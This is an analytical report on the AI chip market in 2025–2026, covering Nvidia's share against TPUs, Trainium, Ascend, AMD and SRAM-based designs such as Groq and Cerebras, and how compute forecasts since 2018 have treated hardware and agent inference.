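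The counts are unstable. *Jon Peddie Research releases its Q3’25 AI Processors Quarterly Update series report* gave 137 companies and $13.5 billion of investment. In January 2026, *Is It Make-or-Break Time for AI Processor Startups?*, which Peddie co-wrote for Electronic Design, gave 146 companies and $28 billion. Investors are unlikely to have doubled the total in a few months, so the firm probably changed what it counted. The January article predicted that the number of independent suppliers would shrink by 40% within a year or two. The next count fell to 135, but the one after that rose to 151, according to GfxSpeak's *JPR releases Q2’26 AIP Quarterly Update report*.

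Going from 99 start-ups to 25 in four years would mean losing about 18 a year, even if no new ones were founded. Acquisitions have averaged seven a year since 2022, so exits would have to speed up considerably for the forecast to hold. That could happen, because by the firm's figures three-quarters of the start-ups had appeared by 2018, many have relied on investors' money since then, and the average one has fewer than ten employees. Peddie considers the six that have each raised over $1 billion the most likely to survive.

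Most of the companies that disappear will probably be sold, and a buyer can keep the engineers and the design. Graphcore's sale to SoftBank reduces a count of independent companies just as a bankruptcy would, although Graphcore's engineers are still designing chips.

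## The mix of AI hardware in 2025 and 2026

Most start-ups that set out to beat the GPU failed or changed direction, and the largest challenge to Nvidia has come from its own customers. The mix of AI hardware can change in three ways. Other companies can make chips that work much like a GPU. A specialist chip can take over one part of the work, such as generating text, while GPUs do the rest. A different kind of machine can also replace today's approach, in which programmable chips do matrix arithmetic on numbers held in HBM. In 2025 and 2026, nearly all the shift away from Nvidia was to chips broadly like its own, above all Google's TPU. Specialist chips won some large contracts, and no replacement got past demonstrations and trial installations.

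### Nvidia's share

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips by the end of 2025, and that those chips supplied over 66% of the computing capacity. Nvidia's share of capacity was larger because many of the other chips were less powerful. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 559,000 TPUs, over half as many as the 1.07 million chips Nvidia sold. Those TPUs had only 22% as much capacity as Nvidia's chips because the most common TPU model had a fifth of an H100's peak speed.

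The newest estimate, in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths in November 2026, apparently six points lower than a year earlier. Epoch AI's own figure was "over 60%" in January 2026. In March, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, which removed roughly 740,000 H100-equivalents from Amazon's total and raised Nvidia's estimated share. If the newspaper used estimates from before this revision, Nvidia's share may not have fallen at all.

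Nvidia's share is higher by other measures. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, expected Nvidia to hold about 70% of the AI chip market in 2025 and to lose share gradually in 2026. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes its dominance as spreading from training into inference. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts mentions of chips in research papers, and projects that Nvidia's chips will account for 44,715 of 49,339 mentions (91%) in 2026.

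| Measure | Nvidia's share | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold, up to late 2025 | About 50% | Epoch AI |
| Computing capacity, late 2025 | Over 66% | Epoch AI |
| Computing power, November 2026 | About 60% | Hindustan Times |
| AI chip market, 2025 | About 70% | TrendForce |
| Mentions in research papers, 2026 | About 91% | Air Street Press |

Nvidia's share of spending overstates its share of computing power because its chips cost more for similar performance. In late 2024, by Epoch AI's estimates, Google paid Broadcom, which supplies its TPUs, about $4,100 for a chip with 93% of an H100's peak speed. Nvidia's customers paid about $25,000 for an H100. Google's price leaves out its own design costs, but these are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.

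Counts of chip mentions in research papers mostly show what academics use. Mentions of TPUs fell by 7% in a year when Google was installing more of them than ever, and Apple's chips, which researchers have in their laptops, appeared more often than AMD's. These counts still matter for software, because researchers who work on Nvidia's chips write and share code for them.

Custom chips are slowly taking a larger share of the AI server market. TrendForce (2026) forecast that servers with custom chips would make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026 and nearly 40% by 2030. On that forecast, most AI servers shipped in 2030 would still contain GPUs.

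### Google's TPU outside Google

Epoch AI found that Google owned more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, with about a quarter of the world's total. TPUs supplied about three-quarters of Google's capacity. Google designs the main structure of these chips, and Broadcom works out their physical layout and orders them from the manufacturer TSMC.

According to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their combined capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, growing faster than the number of chips because the newer chips are more powerful. Broadcom shipped about 283,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2024, so the capacity it shipped grew sevenfold in seven quarters. At the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI gives, the capacity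 of all new AI chips would have grown about fivefold over the same period.

However, the TPU's gain on the rest of the market depends on that one quarter. Up to the second quarter of 2026, its shipments had grown about 3.5-fold, slightly less than the market's fourfold. The jump also came at a quiet time for Nvidia, which had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

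For most of its history, the TPU ran only in Google's own data centres, where outsiders could rent it. According to SemiAnalysis, Ironwood, the seventh generation, is the first that Google sells outright as well as rents to compete for other companies' inference work. Anthropic committed to over a million TPUs, buying about 400,000 and renting the rest.

The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* puts Anthropic's 400,000 Ironwood chips at an estimated $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 each. An Ironwood chip has about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed, so Anthropic pays roughly $11,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI collected estimates of $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU for racks of Nvidia's GB200, a version of the B200, which is $14,000 to $20,000 per H100-equivalent. In tests on actual models, SemiAnalysis found that Ironwood gave up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's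 B200 and B300, which is about what these prices suggest.

Orders for Google's TPUs have kept growing. In the spring, Anthropic's contract for 2027 covered 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity. By September, CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom planned to deliver 5 gigawatts in 2027, after 1 gigawatt of Ironwood in 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that within two days in October, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them, and Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing tied roughly $400 billion of commitments to them. One analyst thinks Google could build more AI chips in 2028 than Nvidia sells (Shilov, 2026, *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*). Chip counts overstate the computing power of whichever company makes smaller chips, although the average TPU has grown from the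 equivalent of a third of an H100 in 2024 to two and a half H100s.

It can take years to get a data centre running after the contract is signed. Air Street Press tracked about 2.1 million of Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell GPUs (the GB200 and its successor) in public announcements up to July 2026, and operators had put just under 5% of them into service.

Moving from an Nvidia GPU to a TPU is a much smaller change for a customer than moving to Cell or Graphcore's IPU was. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) lists Google's Ironwood TPU at a peak of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with 192 gigabytes of HBM and 7.37 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's B200 has a peak of 4,500 trillion, the same amount of memory and 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth. By the roofline formula, memory bandwidth limits the two chips on almost the same programs.

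### Amazon, Huawei, AMD and OpenAI

Amazon's Trainium is also a matrix chip with HBM. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed, so the 1.4 million chips in Epoch AI's revised estimate provide about 940,000 H100-equivalents. Google added twice as much in one quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the Trainium figures as the least certain in its data, and the size of the March correction supports this.

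Huawei's Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, mostly in China. US export controls cut the company off from TSMC, so it depends on a separate supply chain. Its 910B has about a third of an H100's peak speed, and the 910C about three-quarters. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best American chips, which gives Ascend a protected market, so its sales are weak evidence of how it would compete elsewhere.

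AMD sells GPUs of the same general type as Nvidia's, but how the two compare still depends heavily on software. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed 393 recorded sessions of a coding assistant on both companies' chips. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, AMD's MI355X, which has 50% more memory than Nvidia's B200, matched it on performance per dollar until 21 August, when improvements to a shared software package put Nvidia ahead. On GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, Nvidia's chips were up to five times as cost-efficient at high speeds. The gap was so wide that each token would have cost more on AMD's chips even if AMD had given them away, because the operator still pays for power and buildings. On Kimi K3, AMD's own software made the MI355X cheaper than Nvidia's newest rack system over part of the range. None of these results came from changes in hardware.

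OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, began shipping in the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that it runs OpenAI's models at half the cost of a GPU and about as well as Nvidia's newest generation. Broadcom sells the chip, and nobody outside the two companies has published a test of it. CRN reports plans for 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño in 2027.

By July 2026, OpenAI had contracts for 26 gigawatts of computing capacity, with 10 for Nvidia's systems, 10 for Broadcom's and 6 for AMD's, according to Air Street Press. Nvidia's 38% of the total is well below its share of the chips now in use. Most of this capacity does not exist yet, so the contracts reflect OpenAI's plans, and the mix it eventually runs may differ.

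### Which chips trained the leading models

Google trained Gemini 3 Pro, its leading model of late 2025, on TPUs. OpenAI trained GPT-5.2, released around the same time, on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, and xAI trained Grok 4 on Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic uses all three main American product lines: TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic bought its million TPUs mainly for training. Developers have often not published which chips they used for later models.

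So at least one company has trained one of the world's best models without Nvidia's chips. Chinese developers have had more trouble. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. In 2025 it reportedly tried to train a successor on Ascend chips, failed repeatedly and went back to Nvidia. Zhipu, the company behind GLM, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image-generating model entirely on Ascend, so the hardware can train some models.

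### How Groq's and Cerebras's chips differ from a GPU

Groq and Cerebras, two Californian start-ups, left HBM off their processors. Both keep a model's parameters in SRAM, as Graphcore did, which gives very high bandwidth but very little memory for the amount of silicon.

Groq calls its chip a language processing unit (LPU). The first version has 230 megabytes of SRAM, which its arithmetic units can read at 80 trillion bytes per second. The chip has no caches, so every load takes a known time. Groq's compiler can therefore schedule in advance the clock cycle on which each instruction runs and each number moves, even between chips. Itanium's compilers attempted something similar, but could not predict whether a load's data would be in the cache.

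A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits fits on a single H100 but needs 305 of Groq's chips. If each chip does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next, reading all 70 gigabytes at 80 trillion bytes per second takes 0.875 milliseconds. One user could therefore get at most about 1,140 tokens per second, compared with 48 on the H100. The actual speed is lower because the chips also have to exchange data, and Groq's lead shrinks as the work spreads over more chips.

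Cerebras gets more memory onto one chip by making the chip enormous. A factory normally cuts a wafer into about 60 processors the size of an H100, but Cerebras leaves the wafer almost whole and makes it into one processor, the WSE-3, with 900,000 small cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM. Every wafer has defects, so the chip routes data around faulty cores, much as Sony disabled one SPE in each Cell. Keeping data on one piece of silicon also saves much of the energy that other systems use to move it between chips.

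The table shows how many times per second each chip can read its whole memory. If parameters fill the memory and all the chips work on the same token at once, this is also the maximum number of tokens per second that bandwidth allows for one user.

| Chip | Fast memory (GB) | Bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | Full reads of memory per second | Chips needed for a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits |
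|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 42 | 1 |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 | 8.0 | 42 | 1 |
| Google Ironwood | 192 | 7.37 | 38 | 1 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 96 | 3.2 | 33 | 1 |
| Groq LPU, first version | 0.23 | 80 | 348,000 | 305 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 | 21,000 | 477,000 | 2 |

The four chips with HBM score about the same on this measure, while the two SRAM designs score about ten thousand times higher. No real system gets close to 477,000 tokens per second, because other limits apply at much lower speeds.

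Long conversations are the main weakness of these designs. The KV cache that Llama 3 70B builds over about 4,000 tokens would fill six of Groq's first chips. The median request in the DeepSeek tests by Quilici and colleagues had 88,000 tokens. At Llama's rate per token, the cache for that request would take about 29 gigabytes, or some 125 chips for one user. Newer models store much less per token, but coding assistants read far more text than chatbots did.

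### Nvidia's Groq licence and Cerebras's contracts

In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion for a licence to Groq's technology, about three times investors' September valuation of the company. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's first TPU, moved to Nvidia with other senior staff. The licence is not exclusive, and Groq continued as a separate company with its own cloud service. Air Street Press calls the deal an acquisition, which is fair in the sense that Nvidia now controls the design's future.

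Nvidia presented a new version of the LPU in March 2026 as one of seven chips in its Vera Rubin platform. Each LPU has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 trillion bytes per second, and a rack holds 256 of them. For every token, a language model alternates between attention, which reads the KV cache, and feed-forward layers, which need only the model's fixed parameters. Nvidia plans to run attention on the Rubin GPUs, which have room for the cache, and the feed-forward layers on the LPUs. A rack of LPUs has 128 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits would still fill eight racks.

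Cerebras remained independent. In the first half of 2024, it got 87% of its revenue from one customer, the Abu Dhabi company G42. It withdrew its first plan for a stock-market listing in October 2025. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems by 2028 in a deal worth over $10 billion. Amazon then said it would offer Cerebras machines in its cloud, with Trainium chips processing the prompt and Cerebras chips generating the answer. Cerebras listed on Nasdaq in 2026.

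These deals show that some buyers will pay for speed and want fast chips alongside GPUs or Trainium. The scale is still small. OpenAI's 0.75-gigawatt order from Cerebras is about 3% of the 26 gigawatts it has contracted from Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD together.

The standard chips, GPUs and TPUs, are also getting better at the work specialist chips were built for. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A specialist chip therefore has to keep improving faster than the standard ones, as the TPU did when Nvidia added 8-bit arithmetic and matrix units to its products.

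### Models fixed in silicon, light and artificial neurons

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has gone further than Groq or Cerebras. Its first chip, shown in February 2026, stores the parameters of a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in the circuits themselves. The chip never has to fetch them, which removes the bandwidth limit on reading parameters. Taalas reports about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. But the chip can't switch to a different model, and Llama 3.1 8B was 19 months old when the chip appeared. Taalas says it can adapt the design to a new model in about two months by changing only two layers of the chip. It launched with an online demonstration and a trial service for developers.

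Photonic processors do arithmetic with light, for example by dimming a beam in proportion to a number. The multiplication uses little energy, but converting signals between light and electricity also takes energy. In 2025, the American company Lightmatter published results from a photonic processor that ran standard image and language networks, and the German company Q.ANT supplied a photonic machine to a supercomputing centre near Munich. Lightmatter's commercial business is optical links between ordinary chips, where light is already widely used. CRN reports that Broadcom is expanding its production of lasers for such links because of demand from AI data centres.

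Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells, which send a brief signal only when their input passes a threshold, so idle parts of the chip use very little power. In 2024, Intel delivered Hala Point, one of the largest such machines with 1,152 chips, to Sandia National Laboratories for research. Neuromorphic chips are poorly suited to large language models, whose dense matrix calculations keep nearly all of a chip's arithmetic units busy, and no major developer is known to train or serve its models on them.

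## How compute forecasts have treated hardware, 2018 to 2026

IDC's Itanium forecasts depended on the success of a single design. Forecasters of AI compute avoid that problem by counting whatever chips companies will buy, but they still have to estimate how fast those chips will be, what they will cost and how well software will use them. Since 2018 most forecasters have assumed that future chips would be better versions of current ones. That has been true of nearly all the hardware sold since then, but some of the forecasts were still wrong.

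### The four factors

Forecasters usually calculate the compute available to a company or a country like this:

compute = spending × price-performance × utilisation × time

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on H100s at $25,000 each, ignoring the cost of servers and electricity. Each dollar buys about 40 billion 16-bit operations per second at peak. If the chips reach 40% of their peak and run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the company gets 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

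Each factor contains an assumption about architecture. Multiplying by spending assumes every dollar buys working hardware, but the money Intel spent on Nervana's training chips bought almost no compute. Extending a trend in price-performance assumes new generations will arrive as they did before. Utilisation depends on how well programs fit the chip, and most programs reached at most 10% of peak on Knights Landing. If the same $1 billion bought chips with twice the price-performance but only 10% utilisation, the company would get half as many operations. The time factor assumes the hardware arrives on schedule, but the Aurora supercomputer supplied no compute during the first five years it was planned to operate.

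Higher spending has driven most of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that since 2020 the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year, and training costs 3.5-fold. The remaining growth, about 1.4-fold a year, came from cheaper chips and better use of them. Over six years, those rates compound to roughly an 1,800-fold increase from spending and an 8.5-fold increase from everything else.

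### OpenAI's trend line, 2018

In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and grown more than 300,000-fold. They thought the trend could well continue for a while, partly because many start-ups were developing AI chips.

Training compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would have grown about 2.4 million-fold in the six years after 2020. Epoch AI measured growth of about 10,000-fold among the largest language models.

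The 2012 starting point partly explains the difference. AlexNet won on GPUs that year, so the trend included the one-time gain from moving neural networks off ordinary processors. Lennart Heim similarly argues in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series of posts, that a change of architecture can raise performance much faster than transistor counts. Moore's law does not capture such gains, because it describes only the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles about every two years. The growth after 2012 came mainly from GPUs and TPUs, with little from the AI chip start-ups.

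Some researchers expected rising costs to end the trend. According to Heim, Ryan Carey estimated in 2018 that it could last another 3.5 to 10 years before a single training run cost 1% of US economic output. Growth has slowed, but it is still fivefold a year.

### Cotra's price forecast, 2020

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when someone could afford to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. Cotra compared the compute such a system might need, based partly on biology, with the compute a large buyer could pay for. According to Heim's summary, Cotra assumed that chips would run at about a third of their peak and that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years, levelling off after a million-fold improvement by 2100.

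Cotra also sketched how a 144-fold improvement could happen in about 20 years, which is a doubling every 2.8 years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of three, and chip design for neural networks, such as lower precision and faster links between chips, a factor of six. The remaining factor of eight would come from lower prices, as makers spread their development costs over longer-lived designs, accepted smaller margins and produced more. The chip design factor is larger than the transistor factor, but it covers only improvements to known kinds of chip. Cotra called the price forecast probably the least informed part of the model.

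Cotra's forecast has done fairly well so far. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, compared with the 32% that Cotra's doubling time implies. Over three years, that is a 3.3-fold gain against a forecast of 2.3-fold. But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200. The longer-run estimate of a doubling every two and a half years matches Cotra's assumption.

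### Heim's missing AI chip, 2021

Heim looked at architecture more directly, using the example of Bitcoin mining, which repeats one fixed calculation. Miners moved to chips that do only that calculation, which were so much more efficient that nobody could compete without them. Heim wrote that the AI market was large enough to support such chips, but that "there is not the one AI function". If AI settled on a few basic operations, he expected a specialised chip to bring gains of several orders of magnitude.

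Much of that convergence has happened. Transformers made up 74% of Google's neural-network work in 2026. Yet no chip has outperformed GPUs the way Bitcoin chips did. Google's Ironwood TPU has a peak speed only about 3% higher than that of Nvidia's B200, because Nvidia added matrix circuits to its GPUs. Taalas's chip, which stores one model in its circuits, comes closest to Heim's idea, but it is still at the trial stage.

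Custom chips have lowered costs more than they have raised speed. Dean (2025) estimates in *Compute Forecast* that Google spent about $22,000 on AI servers in 2024 for every H100's worth of computing power it added, while Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI spent $36,000 to $39,000, mostly on Nvidia's chips. A forecast based only on hardware speed would have missed this saving, because it came largely from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin.

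### The AI 2027 forecast, 2025

Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a widely read April 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, estimated the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025. It projected 100 million by the end of 2027, or 2.25-fold growth a year.

Dean split the growth in compute into two parts. Each year, chips would do 1.35 times as much arithmetic per unit of area, and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. The second figure comes from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to the processor. Dean expected the capacity for both to double each year, but divided that factor of two by 1.2 because each new generation is harder to make.

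The 1.35 figure extends a historical trend. Dean assumed that Nvidia's best GPUs were a good guide to other companies' chips, which depend on the same factories. This assumption has held less well for Google, whose average chip has improved much faster since 2024, partly because its most common TPU had been a small one.

In Dean's forecast, a new kind of chip hardly changes the world's total compute, but it has a large effect on how many AI systems a company can run. The forecast includes a wave of specialised inference chips in 2027, which raises the average chip's efficiency by 9%, from 2.2 to 2.4 times an H100's. By the end of that year, a leading company uses 6% of its compute, mostly specialised inference chips, to run a million copies of an AI system at 50 times human thinking speed. Dean calculated that figure from memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed.

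### Testing the 2.25-fold growth rate

Dean's 2.25 is close to the recent growth rate of AI chip sales. The capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that average includes the 2023 boom.

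The total stock of chips and the chips added each year are different quantities, and they can grow at different rates. Suppose sales start at 1 unit, jump sixfold, and then grow 2.5-fold a year:

| Year | Sold that year | Growth in sales | Total stock | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 6.0 times | 7 | 7.0 times |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5 times | 22 | 3.1 times |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5 times | 59.5 | 2.7 times |
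| 5 | 93.8 | 2.5 times | 153.3 | 2.6 times |

After a jump in sales, the stock keeps growing faster than sales do, and the two growth rates slowly converge. The world's stock has roughly followed this pattern. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year that Li measured.

The fair comparison for Dean's forecast of 2.25-fold annual growth is therefore about 2.6-fold, so the forecast was somewhat low. Starting from 10 million H100s in March 2025, growth of 2.25-fold a year gives 93 million by the end of 2027, 2.6-fold gives 138 million, and the 3.3-fold average gives 267 million.

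Dean's levels can also be checked against Epoch AI's estimates. Its quarterly estimates from January 2026 add up to about 5 million H100-equivalents sold in 2024, although Epoch AI later cut its figures for Amazon. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts 3.4 million GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks and puts them at roughly 40% of the world's total compute. At about 2.5 H100s per GPU, that implies a total of about 21 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also converted OpenAI's disclosed electric capacity into about 1.7 million H100s.

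| Quantity | Dean's forecast or estimate | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in chips sold | About 2.2-fold a year, 2024 to 2026 | About 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |
| Growth in total stock | 2.25-fold a year, 2025 to 2027 | 2.6-fold in the latest year |
| Sold in 2024 | 5 million H100s | About 5 million |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100s | About 21 million |
| OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 | About 1.6 million H100s | About 1.7 million |

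The OpenAI forecast applies Dean's growth rate for the leading company, 3.4-fold a year, to the 460,000 H100s that Dean estimated it had at the end of 2024.

The two sources disagree more about earlier years. Dean estimated the stock at the end of 2023 as 4 million H100s, while Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 1.6 million. They nearly agree on Nvidia's 2023 sales, at 1.2 and 1.1 million. Most of the gap in the stock comes from chips made before 2022, which Epoch AI's table leaves out, and from companies other than Nvidia and Google, which it includes only from 2024. A smaller starting stock makes later growth look faster, so sales are easier to compare across forecasts than the stock.

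Both kinds of figure count chips sold, not chips running. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) warns that a chip may reach a customer's data centre well after its maker records the sale. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build.

### The H100-equivalent and its limits

Epoch AI converts a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its highest advertised speed for numbers of 8 bits or more by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. A B200, at 4,500 trillion, counts as 2.27 H100s. Dean instead uses total processing performance, which is speed multiplied by bit length. This gives nearly the same result for most chips, because halving the bits usually doubles the speed.

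The table compares this unit with each chip's memory bandwidth, also relative to the H100. The H20 is a GPU that Nvidia made for China.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 1.43 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.27 | 2.39 |
| Google Ironwood | 2.33 | 2.20 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

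The two columns agree well for the B200 and Ironwood, but not for the H20, which counts as about a seventh of an H100 even though its memory bandwidth is higher. By the roofline formula, the H20 could generate text for a single user about 19% faster than an H100.

The unit also leaves out software. AMD's MI300X counts as 1.32 H100s, although it was slower than an H100 in an independent test of 16-bit arithmetic. The unit excludes formats smaller than 8 bits, so it doesn't reflect that Nvidia's GB300 racks are 50% faster than its GB200 racks at 4-bit arithmetic. For some chips, even the 8-bit speed is a guess. Huawei has not published one for the Ascend 910C, so You and colleagues assume it is about twice the 16-bit speed.

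The total also depends on how powerful a chip must be to count as an AI chip. Dean counts only chips with at least about a quarter of an H100's processing performance. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude the H20, Amazon's first Trainium and Google's TPU v5e. Epoch AI estimates that these three and an older AMD chip made up about 14% of the capacity sold in the first three quarters of 2024.

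Some forecasters measure compute by electric power instead. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limited supplies of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Operations grow faster than gigawatts because newer chips do more work per watt. In Dean's forecast, the power needed per H100-equivalent falls by about a fifth each year, so 2.2-fold growth in power would mean about 2.7-fold growth in operations. The unit also affects national shares. China has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because its chips use more power for the same work.

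### What AI agents need from hardware

Arithmetic speed is an especially poor guide to how many AI agents the world's chips can run. An agent, such as a coding assistant, works through many steps and keeps a long record of what it has read and done. Epoch AI estimated how fast all the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. By its estimate, they could generate 20 billion tokens per second if every request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input. That is a 40-fold difference for the same number of H100-equivalents.

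The calculation works like the roofline model. For each stage of the work, Epoch AI compared the time a rack of 72 GPUs needs for arithmetic with the time it needs to move data. B is the number of requests the rack handles at once, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

| Stage | Arithmetic (milliseconds) | Moving data (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the prompts | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
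| Generating the answers | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

The 868 milliseconds is the time the rack needs to read the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters a thousand times, once for each output token. The other 0.5 × B is for reading each conversation's KV cache. A rack can do arithmetic for new prompts while it waits for data, so the total time is the larger of 1.5 × B and about 869 + 0.5 × B. Memory bandwidth is the limit up to about 870 requests, and arithmetic beyond that. (The article also gives the second arithmetic figure as 0.3 × B, which would move the crossover to about 1,090.)

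Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 test runs and found that the racks achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their bandwidth, partly because the bandwidth figure also covers the time GPUs spend exchanging data. With those figures, the crossover rises from 870 requests to about 4,500, so memory is the bottleneck far more often than it would be at the advertised speeds.

The roofline formula also leaves out memory capacity. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that a chip serving agents can have too little free memory to take more requests, leaving its arithmetic units and bandwidth partly idle. With Kimi K2.6, a conversation of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 gigabytes of cache. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of HBM, which leaves room for about 31 such conversations after loading the model. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes, enough for about 2,900.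 The rack has 23 times as many H100-equivalents as the server but holds 92 times as many conversations, or four times as many per H100-equivalent.

Fast links between the chips let all 72 GPUs in the rack share one copy of the model, whereas nine separate eight-GPU servers would each need their own. Operators can also move the caches of idle conversations to cheaper memory. This eases the capacity limit but, as SemiAnalysis explains, requires fast transfers between machines.

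### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, which takes these limits into account. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic, so each unit of arithmetic capacity could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

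Faster memory probably explains only part of this. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and its arithmetic speed 3.4-fold, so the ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic speed was rising about 1.2-fold a year. Most of the remaining gain probably came from larger memories and faster links, as racks of 72 linked GPUs replaced eight-GPU servers. Epoch AI concluded the same month that capacity for both short and long requests would grow about 3.4-fold a year, but its model did not treat the links between chips separately.

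The growth in bandwidth also reverses an older pattern. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the arithmetic speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, which equals the 1.35-fold annual growth Dean used, while their memory bandwidth doubled only every 4.1 years. A forecaster in 2025 who also looked at the bandwidth trend would have expected the capacity to run agents to grow more slowly than arithmetic speed, not faster.

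Other measures show the same gap, though less reliably. Artificial Analysis measures how many coding agents a system can run at once per megawatt while keeping each at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. Dean had expected the power needed per H100-equivalent to fall only by about half between 2023 and 2026. The 20-fold figure is a best case, and it comes from the company that sells the racks. The minimum speed also exaggerates the difference, because it excludes agents that an older system could run only slightly too slowly.

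Nearly all the capacity added in the year that Li measured came from GPUs, TPUs and similar chips with HBM, so the gap opened without a change in the dominant kind of hardware. If the gap stayed the same for two years, a forecaster who assumed a fixed number of agents per H100-equivalent would expect about seven times as many agents, but the hardware could run about 21 times as many.

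## Building a change of hardware into a forecast

Some researchers now think forecasters should model each kind of chip separately, while others have reason to trust a single trend for several more years.

### The case for a model of each architecture

In *The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI* (2026), chip engineer Shafiq and compute governance researcher Biewer argue that one trend line no longer describes AI compute. They object that forecasters count peak arithmetic speed, although large training runs typically use 35 to 50% of it, and less optimized ones 10 to 20%. Better software can therefore add compute without new chips. A company that goes from using 40% of peak to 50% gains as much compute as one that buys 25% more hardware.

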